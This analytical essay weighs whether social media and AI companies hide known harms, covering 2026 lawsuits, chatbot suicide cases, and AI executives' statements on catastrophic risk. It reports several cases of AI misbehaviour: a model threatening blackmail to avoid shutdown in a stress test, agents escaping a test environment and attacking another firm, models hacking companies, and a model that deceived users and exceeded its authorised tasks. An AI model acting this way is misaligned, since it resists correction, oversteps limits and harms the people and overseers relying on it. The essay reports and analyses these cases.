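Zuckerberg has also used a version of the not-proven position. In January 2024 he told a Senate committee that existing research had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. A month earlier, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had reviewed the research and found that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. His statement was therefore closer to a cigarette executive's in 1958 than to one in 1975. But had the senators known about Project Mercury, they might have asked him why Meta had stopped studying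 the question.

### The social media trials of 2026

Thousands of people, school districts and governments have sued social media companies. Many say the companies knowingly designed their products to addict children. The companies deny this and say they have made their apps safer. These are the main outcomes of 2026, most of them from Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026).

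| Month | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March | A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | The jury found both negligent and awarded $6 million |
| March | New Mexico against Meta, over online predators | The jury set a penalty of $375 million |
| May | The first school district chosen for trial | Every company settled |
| July | A Florida teenager against Meta | The plaintiff dropped the case days before trial |
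| August | Most US states against Meta | Meta settled, in the second week of a federal trial |
| October | New Mexico against Meta, over privacy and hate speech | A judge ordered a $25 billion penalty; Meta said it would appeal |
| October and November | Two teenagers against Meta and Snap, Los Angeles | Both companies settled after jury selection began |

The Los Angeles verdict in March is the most direct finding on addictive design. The judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so the jury could find the companies negligent without deciding that anyone had lied. The verdict also concerned one woman, so it doesn't establish how many other teenagers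 the companies have harmed.

The October penalty followed a finding that Meta had misled people about privacy and hate speech, not mental health. The finding helps show how honest the company is, but it is weak evidence of what Meta knew about harm to teenagers.

State attorneys general alleged that Meta knew it was exposing children to serious mental harm and intentionally misled the public about safety, according to News From The States. State officials called the settlement the biggest win for consumers since the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta also accepted court-enforceable limits on how it treats young users.

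Scientific American notes that Meta denied all wrongdoing. As in the 1998 tobacco settlement, the states gave up the chance of a ruling on whether the company had deceived people.

The guaranteed payments are modest for a company of Meta's size. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). That is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Meta will owe the other $5 billion only if other large social media companies adopt similar protections, yet it urged TikTok and YouTube to do so. It may think the extra payment worthwhile if its rivals' protections stop teenagers from leaving for an app with fewer restrictions.

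Settlements also limit what the public learns. The companies settled with the school district in May, which spared Zuckerberg and other executives from testifying at a federal trial due to begin in June (Claims Journal, 2026). Zuckerberg was also due to testify in the states' case when Meta settled it. The fifth prediction has held up well so far, since much of what outsiders know about Meta's research came from a leak, former employees and lawsuits.

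### The chatbot lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed the release of the model he used. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the suit that November. It said he had broken its terms of use, that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

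Both sides' claims about the conversations can be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between. It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew. The family says the company's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI had a record of the danger before he died. But if no employee read the flags, they don't show that any person knew, which is like the problem the courts had with collective knowledge in the tobacco case. The flags may still support a claim of negligence, if a reasonable company would have had someone read them or made the software respond to them.

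OpenAI was more open about this weakness than the cigarette companies were about theirs. On the day the family sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Five months earlier, it had published research with the MIT Media Lab, including a four-week experiment in which nearly a thousand people used ChatGPT. The heaviest users reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on the chatbot. The researchers did not control how long each person used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Still, OpenAI had helped outside scientists study a possible harm of its product and publish an unwelcome result, which counts against the third prediction.

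Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced similar suits from several families, including one from Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son had died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss Garcia's case on that ground. In November, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and other families. No court had decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

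On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed an 83-page complaint calling ChatGPT a dangerous product. He alleges that it has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, and he wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. So far these are only one side's allegations.

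By then OpenAI faced more than twenty lawsuits. In cases about chatbots, courts had also refused to apply Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Those rulings let cases proceed to the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal documents, but they don't establish that a chatbot harmed anyone.

### OpenAI's economic research

Another accusation against OpenAI concerns workers more than users. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four unnamed people, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, had told colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company.

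After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as publish research about problems. A spokesman told Wired that the team did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

If Wired's sources are right, this fits the prediction that unwelcome information comes out through people who leave. But the accounts describe reluctance to publish and do not identify a finished study that OpenAI suppressed. OpenAI also has less exclusive access to the evidence than Philip Morris had with its cigarette butts, because economists can follow jobs and wages in public statistics. Only OpenAI, however, can see in detail what people use ChatGPT for at work.

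### Delay, proof and benefit

The technology companies' papers have come out much sooner than the tobacco companies' did. Claude Teague wrote his survey of cancer research for Reynolds in 1953, and outsiders rarely saw such papers until the 1990s. Project Mercury became public after about five years. This comparison may make the technology companies look better than they should, because nobody can count the papers that are still secret. The tobacco companies would have looked just as open in 1958, since any secret memo from 1953 that outsiders knew about by then had come out within five years.

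The evidence of harm is also weaker than the evidence on smoking was in 1964. Researchers can randomly assign people to give up social media, which Fisher could never have done with smoking. But Allcott and his colleagues measured how adults felt after a month, whereas the lawsuits are about depression and eating disorders in people who say they began using the apps as children. Small effects on adults' moods don't rule out serious harm to some teenagers, but they don't prove it either.

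Even a long list of tragic cases is weak evidence of chatbots' overall effect. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and die by suicide at about the worldwide rate, 9 per 100,000 a year. About 45,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would have talked to it about their plans, because people talk to it about all kinds of things. Families of users who died do have a transcript of what the product did, which smokers' families lacked. A transcript can show that a chatbot gave a terrible answer, but not what would have happened without it.

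Chatbots and social media also do many people a lot of good. Doctors could tell every smoker to quit, but it wouldn't be sensible to tell every student or programmer to stop using AI. These benefits make it easier for a company to reassure people without saying anything false. Suppose a million people in distress talk to a chatbot, and it keeps 300 of them from harming themselves but leads 200 others to do so. Fewer people come to harm than if the chatbot did not exist, so the company could truthfully say its product saves lives, and a study of average effects would show a net benefit. The 200 would still have a serious complaint, especially if the company could tell from its logs who was in danger and could have protected them without losing the benefit to the others.

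## Do AI firms say in public what they believe about catastrophic risk?

The tobacco comparison fits catastrophic risk much less well than harm to users. Cigarette executives spent decades denying that anyone had proved their product dangerous, while several heads of AI companies have volunteered that theirs might kill everyone. Many critics therefore accuse the AI executives of exaggerating the danger for profit.

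### What the heads of AI companies have said

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many academics signed it too.

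Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and CEO, said in a 60 Minutes interview in November 2025 that AI companies that kept quiet about risks could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and didn't talk about them. Some people in Silicon Valley say he overstates the risks to help his business. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he answered that his concerns were genuine, that people could already verify some of what Anthropic does, and that the rest would depend on the future.

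Amodei's demands have grown quickly. In 2025 Anthropic responded to a draft of the California report on frontier AI, and in 2026 Amodei wrote four essays on risk, beginning with *The Adolescence of Technology*.

| Date | View of the danger | What Anthropic or Amodei wanted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026 | "Light-touch" rules on publishing safety practices |
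| January 2026 | A serious test, which humanity can pass | Sober planning, without "doomerism" |
| June 2026 | The evidence of risk is now undeniable | More than the earlier measures |
| September 2026 | AI could outrun its makers' ability to control it | Slower progress and outside evaluators inside each company |
| November 2026 | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | A law with audits, evaluators and speed limits |

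In the June essay, Amodei wrote that the earlier policy measures were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". This suggests that Anthropic had been asking for less than its chief executive thought the danger required. Lobbyists often do this, and he disclosed it himself. But anyone who had judged how worried he was by Anthropic's modest requests in 2025 would have underestimated it.

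In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's models had attacked another company. According to Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had worked together over several months to escape a secure test environment, then attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI firm. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

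He proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, responded favourably.

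### Why critics distrust the warnings

Warnings about catastrophic risk could benefit AI firms in several ways. Customers may assume that an AI powerful enough to end the world would also be good at ordinary work such as accounting. Talk of extinction may distract people from harms that are already happening. Frightened legislators may also pass rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow.

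Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of existential risk is a distraction. The cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 asked for more evidence of present harm, he says, while AI executives direct attention to future harm. His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement, and a few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken the Act.

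Musk's behaviour is hard to defend, since he was setting up his own AI company at about the time he signed the moratorium letter. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign it, so they broke no promise. A White House report of October 2016 mentioned the idea that AI might drive humans extinct, although Kayser-Bril also writes that older government documents never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. The report concluded that such worries should have little effect on policy at the time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave politicians an obvious reason to reconsider.

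The distraction theory also fits Amodei poorly, because he often talks about nearer-term harms. He told CBS that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes the stronger criticism that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected ordinary harms, such as chatbots' errors. Criminals have used its chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes. But a company could have those priorities because it sincerely believes that catastrophe is the bigger problem.

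In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded by accusing Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or rules bent in its own favour. He said people were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get rid of open models, which anyone can download (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that concentrate the industry and make it less transparent. Petti could be right even if everyone who expresses that fear is sincere.

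Events have since undermined part of LeCun's charge. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September Google disclosed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. Calling the danger speculative was reasonable in 2025 but much less reasonable a year later.

The best evidence of self-interest is in Amodei's essay, where he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei proposed this, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't think the companies should police themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

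### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called all these stories "clearly false". He gave three arguments.

His first point is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize with LeCun for their work on deep learning.

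Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey. Suppose 35% of all researchers held the 10% view and were twice as likely to reply as the others. They would then make up 0.35 × 2 ÷ (0.35 × 2 + 0.65), or 52%, of the respondents. The 35% would still be a lot of researchers, but not a majority. The survey also can't show that outsiders are "just as" concerned as insiders, because Alexander gives no matching figures for company staff. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger.

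Still, the survey and the two scientists show that the companies did not invent the fear. A company's motive for repeating it could nevertheless be commercial, just as an insurance salesman can talk about real fires to sell policies.

Alexander's second argument is that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long discussion of AI risk with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he worried that companies in an arms race would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. The 2013 discussion is strong evidence that his concern is sincere, because he wasn't yet paid to work on AI.

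The test gives less support to the belief that matters most to his business, which is that a careful company should build dangerous AI itself. He had no stake in that idea in 2013, and now he has an enormous one. Although Anthropic's profits can't have created his fear of AI, they could have created his confidence in the company's approach.

Altman passes the test too, but his later statements are harder to interpret. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. If his warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect more of them as OpenAI acquired more products to sell. He may have become more optimistic, or he may have sounded more optimistic because investors and customers preferred it. His support for slowing down in 2026 followed an alarming failure at his own company, so it could reflect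 either sincere worry or a wish to appear worried.

The third argument, that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", has some merit. The cigarette companies thought that a single admission of harm could ruin them in court, while AI executives have made dozens of such admissions. If warnings were good for sales, other rich technology companies should have issued them too. Instead, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018.

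But the warnings have not obviously hurt Anthropic. By November 2025 about 300,000 businesses were using Claude, and the company had made safety central to its brand. A newcomer competing with Google may gain more from a reputation for caution than Amazon would. The argument is good evidence against the theory that the executives made up the danger, but weak evidence against the theory that they believe in it and have found the warnings useful.

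### People who play the risk down

Executives who say the risk is small also have something to gain. Here is how the main speakers do on two of the simpler tests.

| Speaker | What they gain if people believe them | Did they hold the view before the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A reputation for safety, and perhaps rules that burden rivals | Yes, on the danger |
| Altman | Much the same | Yes, on the danger |
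| Zuckerberg | Freedom to build and release AI | Unclear; Facebook already had an AI laboratory when he spoke in 2016 |
| LeCun | Freedom for open models, and for the AI company he now runs | Unclear; he joined Facebook in 2013 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Fewer rules for the AI companies it invests in | No independent record |

A "no" or "unclear" in the last column doesn't show that anyone is insincere. LeCun has publicly defended his view for years against equally eminent colleagues, and he gives technical reasons for it. Zuckerberg's private conduct matched his public statements. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop frightening people about AI. But Metz also writes that Zuckerberg worried lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were doing harm, which is a reason to want the subject dropped whether or not the danger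 is real.

The statement most like a tobacco company's came from Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2023, it said recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow how they reach their answers. This was false, because researchers could explain only small parts of what some models did. Two years later, Anthropic's specialists were still working out why Claude had attempted blackmail in a test.

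Lawmakers can reasonably disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but any specialist could have corrected this claim about the current state of a science. The Tobacco Institute's not-proven position was that questions about smoking remained open. The investor went further and told legislators that an open question had been answered. Whoever wrote the claim may have misunderstood the research, but a firm with that much money in AI could easily have asked an expert, so the error looks at least careless.

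In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that AI warnings are a paid influence campaign. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Each side has accused the other of being a front for the industry, and each can point to real funding behind the other.

### Lobbying and campaign money

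A company that believes in the danger should at least not fight reasonable attempts to control it. OpenAI has a poor record on this. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models. OpenAI then opposed California's 2024 bill, as did Google and Meta. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

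This is evidence against regulatory capture, at least for OpenAI, because a company that wanted a licence to keep out its rivals is unlikely to have argued against licensing. It fits ordinary resistance to regulation better. OpenAI could sincerely have thought that the California bill was badly drafted or that the federal government should make the rules. In August 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

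Anthropic's spending matches its public statements better. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules. Rogelberg notes that the group opposes others backed by OpenAI's investors. One of these, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's donation shows that it was not praising regulation in public while paying to defeat it, but doesn't refute LeCun, because a company seeking regulatory capture would also pay for regulation.

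### Test results, pauses and broken promises

AI companies publish system cards, which report how a new model behaved in safety tests. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that some versions of its Opus model had resorted to blackmail. In one stress test, which Anthropic's researchers discussed with CBS, Claude controlled an email account at an invented company. Claude found that it faced a shutdown and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Anthropic said that nearly all the popular models it tested from other companies did the same, and that it had since changed Claude so that it no longer attempted blackmail.

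Critics call Anthropic's test, in which its AI assistant resorted to blackmail, "safety theater", and the test was certainly staged. But Anthropic discussed the result on television, whereas Philip Morris made Victor DeNoble withdraw his paper on rats that pressed a lever for nicotine. Business customers are also unlikely to want an assistant that blackmails people, so publicizing the result would be a poor way to advertise.

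Some disclosures were slower or less complete. Google disclosed its models' hacking about four months after it happened, though a company may need time to discover such an incident. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

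Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause in some training in August.

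These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence of belief than essays are. They are still ambiguous, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product even if it could never threaten humanity. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop briefly after a visible failure, but not whether it would stop for a year.

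Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. It removed that commitment in early 2026, amid growing competition. Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. A company that sincerely believed in the risk could also conclude that pausing while its competitors continued would achieve little, but the change was also good for Anthropic's business, which makes that explanation harder to believe.

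### What insiders say in private, and when they leave

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, and the lawsuit has revealed private documents from its early years. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email matches what Altman was writing in public at the time, but it is imperfect evidence of his beliefs because Musk was already afraid of AI and Altman wanted his support.

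The clearest gap in those papers between what people believed and what they said is about money. In 2017 Brockman wrote in private notes that if they told Musk they were committed to remaining a non-profit and then changed the company's form three months later, that would be a lie. OpenAI has said that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes out of context.

The New Yorker's report of April 2026, which Alexander quotes, gives similar evidence. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley told executives how AI laboratories might form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Recalling the conversation years later, he said Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?" If his account is accurate, OpenAI's leaders had heard a serious proposal for avoiding the danger, and at least one of them was more interested in beating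 competitors.

People who resign have less reason to protect a company. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 in a post that drew 159 million views (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). He said the industry was "gambling with our lives" and had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, calls AI companies "flawed messengers" about risk but thinks people should take their warnings seriously.

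Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, also wrote, hours before Coxon's post, that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who had left Anthropic in February, wrote of constant pressure there "to set aside what matters most". RealClearPolitics' *Trust Me, Big Tech Has Stopped Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) links to a Guardian article from November in which an anonymous insider at a large technology company complained that trust, safeguarding and privacy were losing out to profit. Readers can't check an anonymous author's position or motives, so the article is weaker evidence than a signed resignation.

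A few resignations can't show what most employees think, since Anthropic alone had more than 2,000 staff by late 2025. But these insiders mainly accused the companies of recklessness rather than concealment. Merrell Williams leaked papers showing that Brown & Williamson knew things it denied in public, whereas Coxon's charge that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly concerns how they handle a danger they have already admitted.

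OpenAI once tried to control what departing employees could say. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought refusing could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists exposed it. While it was in place, outsiders could not assume that former employees who stayed silent were satisfied.

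### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and report on its safety practices. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
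|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Much what an employee may see | What falls within each evaluator's agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto | Their own findings |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

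Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

An outside evaluator who sees an AI model during training could notice a bad result before the company has decided whether to disclose it. The cigarette companies never allowed outsiders this kind of access. Scientists with grants from the Council for Tobacco Research could publish their findings, but they couldn't read Philip Morris's files.

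The weak points are the redactions and delays. A company has good reasons to remove trade secrets or instructions for a cyberattack, but it could also remove an embarrassing result and call it confidential. Readers can judge this only if the evaluator is free to say that something important is missing. Delay matters more for AI than it did for cigarettes because AI products change faster. OpenAI shelved one model in September and released its successor in November, so a report published two months late could describe a model the company had already replaced.

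Both companies also adopted these arrangements voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would prevent a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report.

### Hiding a danger, or underestimating it

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly said in public that AI could be catastrophic, so there is little evidence that the companies are hiding that belief. They could still be concealing particular incidents or test results. They may also be sincere about the danger but too confident that they can manage it.

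Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that if people sincerely believe AI might soon destroy the world and are still building it at full speed, it is natural for outsiders to ask whether they are "some kind of death cult".

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says he would prefer a global pause. Without one, he thinks a careful company that stops alone will only let careless ones overtake it. He would rather have the careful companies reach the brink of superintelligence first, then use their lead of perhaps two or six months to make it safe. He calls this a dangerous plan. Buterin replied that it amounts to having the good side build powerful AI as fast as possible, which less thoughtful people also propose. The plan also requires a company to stop just when its rivals are catching up. Amodei said in February 2026 that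 Anthropic was already under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

Amodei's own theory is slightly different. He hopes Anthropic's example will make other companies more careful, and he denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger. Suppose Anthropic estimates the two effects sincerely but wrongly. The figures are invented.

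| Chance of catastrophe | Anthropic's estimate | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic did not exist | 20% | 20% |
| Effect of others copying its precautions | −5 points | −1 point |
| Effect of a faster race | +2 points | +4 points |
| With Anthropic | 17% | 23% |

In this example, Anthropic could publish every test result and say exactly what it believes, but it would still be making a catastrophe more likely.

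Signs that people sincerely hold a belief are little help in telling whether it is mistaken. The mortgage managers who bought houses in 2005 risked money they could have kept safe. Staying at Anthropic is weaker evidence that an AI researcher believes the company is safe, because changing jobs wouldn't protect the researcher from a global catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would harm people who work at AI companies too, so Roland Bénabou's model of shared denial also fits those companies better than it fits the cigarette makers.

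Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. George Weissman of Philip Morris made a similar promise in 1954, when he said that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought or knowledge that its product harmed consumers. Amodei attached no test result or date to his promise, and Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met. Embedded evaluators could check whether a model had failed a test that Anthropic named in advance, but not the second and third rows of the table, which depend on what Anthropic's rivals would have done without it.
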